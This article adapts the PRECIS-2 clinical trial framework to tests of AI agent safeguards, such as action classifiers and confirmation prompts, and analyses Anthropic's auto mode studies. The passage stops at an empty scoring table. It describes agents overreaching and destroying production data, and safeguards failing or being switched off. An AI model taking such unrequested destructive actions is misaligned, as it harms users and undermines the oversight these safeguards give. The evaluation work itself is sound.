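# Pragmatic and explanatory trial design applied to testing AI agent safeguards

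## What are explanatory and pragmatic trials, and what is an agent safeguard?

In a clinical trial, researchers give a treatment to one group of patients, give another group something else (or nothing), and compare what happens. In a randomised trial, chance decides who goes into which group. An explanatory trial tests whether a treatment can work under favourable conditions, with well-chosen patients, skilled staff and close supervision. A pragmatic trial tests whether the treatment does work in ordinary care, where ordinary doctors give it to ordinary patients and some patients forget to take it. PRECIS-2, a tool from 2015, helps a research team score nine of a trial's design choices on a scale from explanatory to pragmatic.

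The same two questions apply to software that acts on its own. Companies now let AI agents run commands, edit files and send messages, and they add safeguards intended to stop harmful actions before they do damage. A safeguard that catches nearly everything in a laboratory may catch much less once customers have reconfigured it, grown tired of it or switched it off. PRECIS-2 was designed for medical trials, and nobody seems to have published an adaptation of it to agent safeguards. Applying its dimensions to them is therefore a new use, which its designers neither proposed nor tested.

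### Two purposes and two designs

The terms come from a 1967 paper by two French statisticians, *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*. Schwartz and Lellouch argued that researchers formulate most trials badly because they never settle which of two problems they are trying to solve. A year earlier, Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, had separated trials that help a doctor treat the next patient from trials that show whether a drug is promising enough to justify that kind of test. Schwartz and Lellouch went further and worked out what each purpose implies for the design.

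Zwarenstein (2016), in *'Pragmatic' and 'Explanatory' attitudes to randomized trials*, retells their main example. Suppose doctors believe that taking a certain drug for 30 days makes a tumour more sensitive to radiotherapy. One group of patients takes the drug for 30 days and then has radiotherapy. When the comparison group has radiotherapy depends on what the researchers want to know. To find out whether the drug sensitises tumours, they will make the comparison group wait until day 31 too, so that the drug is the only difference between the groups. If they want to know which regimen to prescribe, they will start the comparison group's radiotherapy at once, because that is what a doctor without the drug would do.

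The two designs can give opposite results even if neither trial contains a mistake. The drug might sensitise tumours a little, while the month's delay does more harm than the drug does good. Patients given the drug would then do better in the explanatory comparison, but patients who went straight to radiotherapy would do better in the pragmatic one.

A trial's purpose also affects much of the rest of its design. Armitage (1998), in *Attitudes in clinical trials*, sets out the 1967 argument under four headings: treatments, outcomes, patients and statistical comparison. Researchers with an explanatory aim define the treatment strictly, measure something biological such as tumour shrinkage, and select patients who will follow the regimen. Researchers with a pragmatic aim treat each regimen as a strategy that doctors may adjust, measure survival or symptom relief, and accept a mixed group of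 patients.

The statistical heading is the least familiar of the four. A conventional significance test is designed to limit the risk of declaring a difference where none exists (a type 1 error) and of missing a real one (a type 2 error). Schwartz and Lellouch reasoned that someone who only has to choose between two treatments can ignore type 1 errors, since picking either of two equally good treatments harms nobody. That person should instead worry about choosing the worse treatment when the true difference exceeds a specified amount, and they called the probability of this third error gamma. According to Zwarenstein, planning a trial around gamma would cut the number of patients by more than half, but trialists never took up the idea. Armitage thought it too simple, because doctors rarely change a therapy on the basis of a single trial, especially when the difference is not statistically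 significant.

Schwartz and Lellouch closed their paper by saying that most trials had "adopted the explanatory approach without question", although the pragmatic approach would often have been easier to justify. Nearly fifty years later, Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015) also complained, in *The PRECIS-2 tool*, that researchers often want to inform a real decision but then, almost by default, design a trial that is more explanatory than their purpose warrants. Armitage, however, had argued in 1998 that practice at the time leaned very heavily towards the pragmatic, since ethics and money rule out all but very small trials of regimens that no doctor would prescribe.

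These judgements conflict less than they appear to, because Armitage's reason concerns the treatments. Researchers can compare two regimens that doctors really use and still recruit unusually healthy patients at unusually good hospitals. He also observed that both attitudes tend to compete within one trial, which is a good reason to grade each design choice separately rather than give the whole trial a single label.

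Two heart attack trials from 1986 used very different designs to test the same treatment, 1.5 million units of the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase. According to Zwarenstein, the ISAM investigators enrolled 1,700 patients at specialist hospitals, excluded people over 75, accepted only patients within six hours of their first symptoms, and used placebo infusions so that neither patients nor doctors knew who had the drug. The GISSI investigators enrolled 11,806 patients in 176 coronary care units, over 90 per cent of such units in Italy. They accepted patients up to 12 hours after the first symptoms unless the drug was unsafe for them, and left the rest of the care to each hospital. After 21 days, 10.7 per cent of the GISSI patients on streptokinase had died, compared with 13 per cent of the controls. The ISAM investigators found no statistically significant difference in deaths and devoted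 most of their discussion to enzyme levels, a sign of damage to the heart muscle.

Zwarenstein rightly presents the Italian trial as the one doctors could use, but much of the contrast between the two trials comes from their size. A trial of 1,700 patients would probably miss a difference of 2.3 percentage points, whichever patients it enrolled. The pragmatic design helped indirectly, because simple entry rules and minimal data collection made a trial of nearly 12,000 people feasible. The two trials are not evidence that ordinary conditions make a treatment look better. Whether pragmatic trials find smaller effects is a separate and contested question.

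### Efficacy, effectiveness and a fair comparison

Efficacy is the effect of a treatment under ideal conditions, and effectiveness is its effect in normal practice. Armitage credits this usage to the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. An explanatory trial estimates efficacy, and using that estimate as a measure of effectiveness means assuming that nothing important changes between the trial and the clinic.

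That assumption concerns applicability, which is how useful a result is in the particular setting where someone must make a decision. Applicability differs from internal validity, which is whether the treatment, rather than a prior difference between the groups, caused the difference in outcomes. Randomisation protects internal validity, but Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009) point out in *Making trials matter* that it does not by itself make a result applicable outside the precise situation of the trial, and that methodologists have given applicability much less attention than internal validity.

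A study can have internal validity without applicability, or applicability without internal validity. In the 1990s, a network of ten academic centres in the United States began testing treatments for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, with extra staff and equipment beyond usual care. Loudon and colleagues report that intensive care units later had difficulty adopting one of its findings, on gentler ventilation, in their normal work. That difficulty doesn't cast doubt on the comparison within the trial. Conversely, if a clinic gives a new drug to whoever asks for it and compares them with everyone else, it studies ordinary patients in an ordinary setting but doesn't make a fair comparison. PRECIS-2 covers only applicability, so a study could earn the most pragmatic score on every dimension and still lack a fair comparison. It refers readers to other tools for assessing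 internal validity.

Intention-to-treat analysis bears on both properties. Researchers compare the groups as chance assigned them, whether or not people took what they were assigned. This keeps the groups comparable and resembles practice, where some patients stop taking their pills. Departing from it can mislead badly. Zwarenstein recounts that when the US Food and Drug Administration had the data from a trial of the heart drug Anturane reanalysed, the statistician found that the submitted results left out a number of patients. Once they were included, the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

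Intention-to-treat analysis is now standard even in explanatory trials, though Schwartz and Lellouch supported it less than their reputation suggests. They told Armitage that they would support it only where the trial protocol had defined the strategy under study in that way. Armitage also records the objection that patients in a trial probably skip treatment at a different rate from patients outside it, so the trial may imitate practice poorly.

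### How PRECIS-2 works

PRECIS stands for Pragmatic Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary. A group of 25 trialists and methodologists developed the first version between 2005 and 2008 and published it in 2009 as a wheel with ten spokes, one for each domain of trial design. It had no numerical scale, some of the domains overlapped, and users asked for better guidance. To revise it, Loudon and colleagues consulted more than 80 trialists, clinicians and policymakers, and had 19 raters try the new version on 15 trial protocols. They added domains for recruitment, setting and organisation and dropped those on the comparison treatment, leaving nine.

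| Domain | What the team considers | A choice that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | How similar are the participants to the people who would get the treatment in usual care? | Excluding people likely to respond weakly |
| Recruitment | How much extra effort goes into finding participants? | Advertising that a normal clinic would not do |
| Setting | How different is the place from the usual one? | A single specialist centre |
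| Organisation | How far do staff, skills and resources exceed the usual? | Extra training for the staff |
| Flexibility (delivery) | How much freedom do providers have in giving the treatment? | A strict protocol for dose and timing |
| Flexibility (adherence) | How much freedom do recipients have in following it? | Withdrawing patients who miss sessions |
| Follow-up | How closely do researchers monitor participants, compared with usual care? | More frequent visits |
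| Primary outcome | How directly does the main measure matter to participants? | A blood test in place of an illness |
| Primary analysis | How much of the data enters the main comparison? | Leaving out people who did not comply |

Each domain gets a score from 1 (very explanatory) through 3 (equally pragmatic and explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). The score depends on where the result is meant to be used. A trial in a country's most specialised intensive care units scores high on setting if the researchers want to guide those units, and lower if they want to guide all intensive care units. Extra staff do not lower a trial's score if the researchers declare them an essential part of the treatment, since anyone who adopts the treatment will have to hire them too.

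Loudon and colleagues describe four steps for using the tool. The team first decides whether it wants to know if the treatment can work under ideal conditions or if it does work under usual ones. Next, it considers its design choice in each of the nine domains, perhaps by imagining the most explanatory and most pragmatic options. It then scores the choices and marks the scores on the wheel, leaving a domain blank where it is unsure. Finally, it checks whether the whole set of choices fits the aim from the first step, and changes the design if it does not. The tool is mainly for planning, but Loudon and colleagues also scored several finished trials and expect it to help in appraising published work.

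One of their examples is a trial of prednisolone and acyclovir for Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness on one side of the face. They give it a score of 2 for eligibility because its patients had to meet requirements that ordinary patients don't. In Britain a general practitioner usually diagnoses the condition, but to enter the trial a patient had to see a senior ear, nose and throat specialist within 72 hours of the first symptoms and have the diagnosis confirmed.

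The trial scores 1 for its primary outcome, the lowest score possible, because of how the researchers measured it. The outcome was recovery of facial function, which is surely what a patient with a drooping face cares about. But three experts independently graded recovery from photographs using the House-Brackmann scale, which requires training and which general practitioners do not routinely use. Researchers can therefore choose the right outcome and still measure it in a way that differs from usual practice. Sullivan and Donnan, who helped develop the tool, had also worked on the Bell's palsy trial, so the scores are unlikely to be an attack on it.

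A low score is not a fault in itself. Loudon and colleagues insist that the tool is meant to make researchers match their design to their aim, whatever that aim is. In *Pragmatic Elements*, a guide from the Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory of the US National Institutes of Health, O'Brien and Weinfurt likewise write that a pragmatic design is not inherently better or worse.

The explanatory approach is the right one when the question is whether a treatment's claimed mechanism exists, as a dispute from the 1780s shows. Franz Mesmer claimed to heal people in Paris by "animal magnetism" and proposed to compare his patients openly with patients under orthodox care. Zwarenstein notes that this comparison could not have separated the effect of a physical force from the effect of Mesmer's suggestion. The royal commissioners wanted to know whether the force existed, so they ran blinded tests and found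 no evidence of it.

The two designs also support different conclusions. If a treatment fails in an explanatory trial, where conditions are arranged in its favour, researchers can be fairly confident that it does not work and can drop it. If it fails in a pragmatic trial, the cause might be the treatment itself, careless delivery, or patients who never took it. Success in a pragmatic trial supports adopting the treatment in similar places, whereas success in an explanatory trial leaves open whether the treatment will also help patients outside the trial.

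### Agents, dangerous actions and safeguards

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a user's goal by taking actions in software. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that operate browsers, desktops, files and command lines. It describes a loop in which the agent receives a partial view of the software, updates its internal state, and issues an action. According to the survey, a mistake that would often remain text in a chatbot's answer can lead to a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended transfer when an agent makes it in a live system.

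The form of an agent's action is a poor guide to its consequences. A single click may confirm a destructive operation. A shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, can combine many small steps and usually gives the agent more direct control over files and networks. The agent may also act on outdated information, because a window can change after the agent reads it and before it clicks. Some of the resulting errors are easy to undo, but others are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a message that the recipient then reads.

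A dangerous action is one that is irreversible, destructive or outside what the user authorised. The last criterion depends on context, because the same command to delete a folder can be what one user asked for and a disaster for another.

A safeguard is any mechanism outside the agent's own judgement that is meant to stop or catch a harmful action. Caution that a developer trains into the model does not count. Four kinds of safeguard are common, and this section describes each using the same example, in which a user asks an agent to free some disk space and the agent proposes to delete a folder of old backups.

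- Permission rules are limits that someone fixes in advance. If the rules let the agent delete files only in the downloads folder, they stop this command whatever the agent's reasons for it.
- An action classifier is a model that inspects the proposed action, perhaps together with the user's request, and allows or blocks it. It has to judge whether these backups are expendable, and it can be wrong in either direction.
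- A confirmation step is a prompt that shows the command to a person and waits for approval. It protects the backups only if that person reads the prompt and understands it.
- A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the agent works. The deletion goes ahead, but it can reach only the files inside, so the real backups survive if the user has kept them elsewhere.

A company can use all four together, but they fail in different ways, and testing one reveals little about the others. Chen and colleagues list further controls, including rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state and so helps only if that state still exists.

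Two rates describe how well a safeguard sorts actions. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, which statisticians call the false-negative rate. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops, or the false-positive rate. As formulas:

miss rate = dangerous actions allowed ÷ all dangerous actions

false-block rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions

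In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a week, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 harmless. The action classifier blocks 16 of the dangerous ones and lets 4 through, so its miss rate is 4 ÷ 20, or 20 per cent. It also blocks 49 of the harmless ones, so its false-block rate is 49 ÷ 980, or 5 per cent.

Neither figure means much alone. A classifier that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero, but its false-block rate is 100 per cent and it would be unusable. The rates also don't measure severity. The four missed actions might waste ten minutes of the user's time or destroy a year's records.

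The two rates also have different denominators, so the 5 per cent looks better than it is. The classifier blocked 65 actions, of which 49 were harmless. The user therefore saw about three mistaken blocks for every justified one, and might well switch the classifier off by the end of the week.

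## Who is the participant, and what is usual care, when the treatment is a safeguard?

The invented agent in the last example proposed 1,000 actions in a week, all for one user. A researcher who tested the classifier on that week's work could count each action as a participant, for a total of 1,000, or count the user as the only one. Drug trials rarely raise this problem, because the person who takes the drug is also the person whose recovery is measured. A safeguard acts on a command, protects a user, and often runs because an administrator turned it on. Researchers have to decide which of the three is the participant before they can randomise.

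### Actions, sessions, users and organisations

The smallest possible participant is a single proposed action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used this unit to test the action classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 253 separate actions that would change files or systems. A test like this gives a miss rate directly and is easy to repeat because it needs no users.

Randomising single actions, with a coin toss deciding whether the classifier checks each one, is harder to justify. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer path. A block on one action therefore changes the next one, so the unchecked actions no longer show what the agent would have done without a classifier. Statisticians call this interference between participants.

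Randomising whole sessions avoids most of the interference, since the agent's retries fall inside the session, but the result then applies to sessions rather than single actions. The chance that at least one dangerous action gets through in a session can't be calculated from the classifier's miss rate alone. Suppose a classifier misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions and an agent attempts three of them in one session. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 per cent. Real misses probably cluster, because three attempts at the same deletion may fool the classifier for the same reason, and the true figure would then be lower.

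Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions in which the user approved actions manually with sessions in auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic searched sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, looking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database. It found such harm in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. Users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to how risky the work was, so the comparison is not randomised. And if auto mode changes how often sessions get flagged, percentages of flagged sessions are a poor guide to the risk in an ordinary session.

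Users also learn, tire and change their settings from one session to the next, which a trial can capture only if it follows them over time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three groups totalling 113 people without software backgrounds. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, another left the decisions to a model, and the third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

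The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved each action. The rules were seldom the immediate cause, since 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under them did so after a rule required the person's approval and the person gave it. A test that treated actions as the participants and counted a prompt as a catch would have scored all 133 as successes.

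Some settings reach a whole organisation at once. Anthropic reports that the company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. In a trial that randomised companies, Garner would be one unit, however many employees supplied data. Colleagues resemble one another, so statisticians discount their number by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (people per organisation − 1) × intraclass correlation

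The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike colleagues are than strangers. If it were 0.02, an invented but unremarkable value, the design effect for 550 people would be about 12, and they would provide roughly as much information as 46 unrelated users. Despite this loss of information, the trial would include the administrator's choices and the damage that one person's agent can do to a colleague's files.

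The choice of participant depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. An engineer comparing two versions of a classifier can learn a lot by randomising single actions. A vendor choosing a default needs to randomise users or larger groups, because the default's effect depends on what people do with it.

### Who receives a safeguard and who provides it

In PRECIS-2, Loudon and colleagues allow the participants to be recipients of a treatment, providers of it, or both, as individuals or in clusters. For a safeguard, the user is most naturally the recipient, and the vendor or administrator is the provider. The agent doesn't correspond to anyone in a medical trial, and its dangerous actions are more like the illness.

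*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which scientists use agents to run computing workflows. The platform's administrators act as the provider by setting an approval policy for every user's agent. The agent may edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. Scientists receive this policy much as patients receive a hospital's standard regimen.

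Trial roles are harder to assign for a confirmation step, because the user both receives the protection and does the checking. PRECIS-2 scores delivery and adherence separately, and a single user could seem to belong under both. One simple rule is to count whatever the vendor or administrator sets up as delivery, and whatever users then do with it as adherence, including approving a command without reading it. By this rule, a lone developer who loosens the vendor's settings is a non-adherent user. One could object that she is acting as her own administrator and may know her own risks better than the vendor does, but the rule at least ensures that each decision is scored only once.

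Some trials test ways to change providers' behaviour, such as training or feedback for healthcare professionals. Researchers had been unsure how to apply all nine of the tool's domains to these trials, so Norton, Loudon and colleagues (2021) adapted it in *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent*. The equivalent here might be a trial of whether a security briefing persuades administrators to turn a classifier on.

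In the adapted tool, PRECIS-2-PS, the primary outcome has to matter to the professionals instead of the patients, which could change a safeguard trial's score considerably. An administrator may care most about complaints from staff, while the staff care about their files, so the same outcome could score a 5 at one level and a 2 at the other. It therefore makes sense to score the levels separately. *Integrating pragmatic and implementation science randomized clinical trial approaches* reports that raters could reliably use both tools on trials with patient and provider targets. But all this evidence comes from medicine, and Norton and colleagues had tried their version on only four trial protocols.

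### Usual deployment and the choice of comparator

The counterpart of usual care is usual deployment, meaning how agents and their safeguards are ordinarily configured and used, which is not the same as the vendor's default. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of every file write and shell command by default (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Yet Anthropic later reported that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and that 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A comparison group in which everyone had the default prompts would therefore not have represented usual deployment.

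Usual deployment also differs between products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports, for example, that the coding agent Devin asks the user to approve a plan and later the finished code, while OpenAI's Codex asks when it needs to go beyond its sandbox. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), found that users often have to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions they can't see into or control very well.

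Usual care can also change overnight. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though not yet for enterprise customers. A trial with "the current default" as its comparator would have tested a new safeguard against prompts if it began in July, but against a classifier if it began in September. Researchers therefore need to describe the comparator and date it, not just call it "usual deployment".

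The comparator could be no safeguard, human confirmation or the current default. As in the radiotherapy example, a pragmatic comparison needs whichever of these people would otherwise use. PRECIS-2 doesn't score this choice, so a trial could score high on all nine domains even if nobody uses its comparator in practice. Comparing a classifier with no safeguard shows what the classifier adds, which is mainly an explanatory question. But for people who already skip every prompt, having no safeguard is usual deployment, so the same comparison is pragmatic.

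The same classifier can look good or bad depending on what counts as usual care. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the auto mode classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real dangerous actions collected from its employees' sessions. Anthropic called this a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. At that rate, the classifier would stop 83 of 100 such actions. That is 83 more than with no safeguard, but 12 fewer than a hypothetical reviewer who read every command and caught 95.

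Few people are that reviewer. In the study that Anthropic published in August, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. As the programmer Simon Willison points out, every tester had the same experience, so Anthropic was comparing two judgements of each command rather than two groups of people. The classifier caught 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers caught six that the classifier missed.

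Yan's results suggest that even "human confirmation" is too vague a description of a comparator. Participants in the standing-rules group wrote 140 rules, four each, which implies 35 participants. They faced 245 overreaching actions in total, of which 148 went ahead, so the group blocked about 40 per cent. Adding the differences that Yan reports gives blocking rates of about 60 per cent for people who approved each action and 54 per cent for automated review. People who approved each action did at least as well as the model, although a six-point gap means little in a study this size.

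The two studies used different commands, models and people, so their block rates are not directly comparable. Still, the way people reviewed the actions probably explains part of the gap between 14 and 60 per cent. Yan's participants practised on examples first, and more than a third of the actions they then saw were overreaching. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in the middle of routine work, which is closer to how most people encounter one. A protocol that uses human confirmation as its comparator should also specify how many prompts people see, what practice they get and how rare the dangerous prompts are.

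The comparator also affects how disruptive a safeguard is found to be. Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. Those interruptions would be a new nuisance for someone who previously had no safeguard, but someone who had been approving every command would be interrupted far less often than before.

### The nine domains for a safeguard test

The table below adapts the nine domains to safeguard tests. The adaptation is new, and nobody has checked whether two people using it would give the same study the same scores. As in medicine, the scores depend on where someone intends to use the result.

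| Domain | A score of 1 (very explanatory) | A score of 5 (very pragmatic) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Researchers select users, tasks and dangerous actions that suit the safeguard | The test includes the users, tasks and dangerous actions of the deployment, in their usual proportions |
| Recruitment | Researchers hire testers or write the test cases themselves | Users and actions enter the test through ordinary work |
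| Setting | The agent works in one simulated environment | The agent works with live files, accounts and services at several organisations |
| Organisation | The vendor's specialists tune and supervise the safeguard | Existing staff run it with their usual time, skills and budget |
| Flexibility (delivery) | The protocol fixes one configuration for everyone | Administrators configure the safeguard as they normally would |
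| Flexibility (adherence) | Users cannot switch the safeguard off, or researchers remove those who ignore it | Users can ignore, weaken or switch off the safeguard as they normally could |
| Follow-up | Researchers watch sessions and question users about each incident | Researchers rely on ordinary logs and incident reports |
| Primary outcome | Experts count blocked test commands | Researchers count the data, money or working time that users lose |
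| Primary analysis | Researchers analyse only sessions in which the safeguard ran as intended | Researchers analyse everyone in the group to which chance assigned them |

The eligibility row differs most from the original, which is about people. A safeguard test could enrol ordinary users but show them commands that no agent would propose, so the row has to cover actions as well. Follow-up is easier to keep pragmatic than in medicine, because many agents already log their actions and researchers can read the logs without contacting anyone.

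When a test has no users, how to score adherence depends on whether users could disable the safeguard in deployment. Loudon and colleagues leave the adherence domain blank for surgical trials because a patient under anaesthetic cannot fail to comply, inside the trial or outside it. The same reasoning applies to a classifier that an administrator has locked on for everyone. But if customers can disable the classifier, a benchmark without users removes a difficulty that exists in deployment, so the appropriate score is 1.

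### The nearest published frameworks

Two recent frameworks apply clinical trial methods to AI, but in both the AI system is the treatment. In a safeguard test, the agent is the source of the risk, and the treatment is the safeguard that restrains it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives 33 guidelines for trials that randomise people to have access to an AI system or not, and then measure how well they perform. Many of the guidelines would also make sense for trials of a safeguard, such as those on justifying the control condition (no tool, an alternative tool or standard practice) and making intention-to-treat the primary analysis. Kelly and colleagues also want every abstract to state whether the trial concerns efficacy or effectiveness, but they offer no scale for telling the two apart and do not cite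 PRECIS-2.

Some of their other advice would push a safeguard test towards the explanatory end. They recommend attention checks to screen out careless participants, but careless approval is much of what a test of a confirmation step needs to measure. They recommend identical interfaces for both groups apart from the AI assistance, but a confirmation prompt is part of the interface, so researchers testing one cannot hold the interface constant. Screen recording, which they suggest for monitoring compliance, might well make people read more carefully than they do at work. The harms they list, such as over-reliance and loss of skill, happen to people who use AI, so damage done by an agent, such as deleting a database, would need a separate category.

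This advice is reasonable for studying how AI access changes human performance, which is the question Kelly and colleagues address. They exclude benchmark-only evaluations, which rules out most action-level tests of classifiers. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

*Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation* (You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) sets out four phases, modelled on those of drug development, for hospitals that want to introduce AI tools. The first three cover safety, efficacy, and effectiveness in comparison with an existing standard. A company introducing a safeguard could follow the same sequence, and the explicit comparison with an existing standard is useful for the reasons that the auto mode figures illustrate. But the phases are not a way to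 grade a study's design. A company could run its effectiveness phase with hired testers in a copy of its systems, and only a domain-by-domain score would show how much that differed from ordinary use.

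## How do two real safeguard tests score on the nine dimensions?

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers and its analysis of flagged customer sessions both compare manual approval in Claude Code with the auto mode classifier. Anthropic reported both in the August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become the default. It had a commercial interest in the classifier coming out ahead, because it sells the agent, built the classifier, and promotes auto mode in the same announcement as a way to get more work done.

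### The experiment with paid testers

The testers worked in an environment created only for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the research vendor was recording. The dangerous command each tester saw was only a change to the text of one permission prompt, so approving it did no damage.

The table below compares the testers' verdicts with the classifier's. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of disagreements, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction.

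| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 commands, so easier commands can't explain the classifier's higher block rate. They disagreed on 806 commands, of which the classifier blocked 800 and the testers blocked 6. The difference in block rates is (800 − 6) ÷ 1,053, or 75 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 73 to 78 points, assuming the pairs are independent.

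The table also shows that testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding a person as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Testers refused 13.6 per cent of commands overall, so they would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their judgements were unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people too. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that a classifier was unsure about, but the experiment did not test this.

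The narrow confidence interval could be misleading, because Anthropic does not report how many different commands the study used. If there were ten, shared equally among the testers, a classifier that always blocked nine and always allowed the tenth would score 90 per cent, and that score would be based on only ten commands, however many testers took part. The human result is more reliable because 1,053 different people made the decisions, although it also depends on which commands they saw.

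Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so the experiment measured miss rates, about 86 per cent for the testers and 11 per cent for the classifier, but could not measure false-block rates.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains much of the testers' decline, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved things quickly from the start. The overall rate of 13.6 per cent is closer to the early figure, which suggests that most testers met the dangerous command well before their fiftieth prompt. With more long sessions, the same testers would have had a lower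 overall rate.

It is hard to know whether the testers were more or less careful than ordinary users. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, participants said that how closely they scrutinize an agent depends partly on the task's importance and the action's consequences. Testers in an artificial environment have no files to lose, which would tend to make them careless, but knowing that someone is evaluating them would tend to make them careful. The testers' occupation is also a little unclear, because the announcement's text calls them professional testers, while the caption of the chart that Willison reproduces calls them developers.

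Like hired testers, developers who use coding agents can approve actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 such developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The survey excluded people who failed attention checks or finished very quickly, so its respondents were, if anything, unusually attentive. But a developer who approves requests to read files without looking closely might still stop at a command to delete a database. The survey therefore makes Anthropic's result more believable but doesn't confirm its size.

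### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic drew the flagged sessions only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded every session on two scales from 0 to 10.

The first scale measured the severity of any harm:

- 0 meant a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
- 7 meant damage to a production system, one that a business depends on, such as deleting rows from its database.
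- 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code.

The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The headline figures cover harm at severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, which occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every severity level it tested. It does not give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

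It also does not report how often the grading model agreed with human reviewers, or whether the model could tell which safeguard a session had used. Dal-Ré, Janiaud and Ioannidis (2018), in *Real-world evidence*, argue that pragmatic trials should avoid blinding, except that the people who assess outcomes should, where possible, not know which treatment a patient had. A grader that reads a whole session could probably tell which safeguard the session had used.

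Grading errors could favour either safeguard. If the grading model treated a user's click on "approve" as evidence that the user wanted the action, it would undercount unrequested harm in the manual sessions. It would undercount harm in the auto mode sessions if it and the classifier missed the same dangerous actions, as two similar models might.

A formula makes the problem with studying only flagged sessions more precise:

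harmful share of flagged sessions = harmful share of all sessions × (flagging rate among harmful sessions ÷ flagging rate among all sessions)

A user choosing a mode needs the first term on the right, but Anthropic published only the term on the left. In an invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 63 are harmful, so the two modes are equally risky. The safety systems flag all 63 harmful sessions in each mode. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions are harmful. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, 2.4 per cent are. These percentages match the two Anthropic published, and in this example they differ only because harmless sessions are flagged more often in auto mode.

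Such a difference is plausible because auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, which gives the safety systems more actions to react to. But the systems may also flag dangerous attempts at the same rate in both modes, whether or not the attempts succeed, in which case the comparison would be fair on this point. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing the flagging rate for each mode and grading a random sample of unflagged sessions.

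Users' free choice of mode could also distort the comparison. When Anthropic announced the new default, it still recommended reviewing high-stakes production changes manually. Users who already did so in May would have done their riskiest work under manual approval. Manual sessions would then have more production damage even if the two safeguards were equally good. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. For example, a drug that doctors give mainly to their sickest patients can appear to make people ill. The bias might also favor manual approval, if the users who turned on auto mode were bolder and had riskier projects.

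### Scores for the two studies

Nicholls, Zwarenstein and colleagues argue in *The importance of decision intent within descriptions of pragmatic trials* that reviewers should not grade finished trials on their design features alone, because whether a feature is suitable depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. Here, Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and it used the answer to set the default for individual and team subscribers. The scores below therefore measure how closely each study resembles ordinary use on those plans.

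These scores are new judgements based on Anthropic's published account and the adapted domains. Neither Anthropic nor the designers of PRECIS-2 has endorsed them. PRECIS-2 is a tool for randomised trials, and neither study was randomised.

| Domain | Paid testers | Flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|
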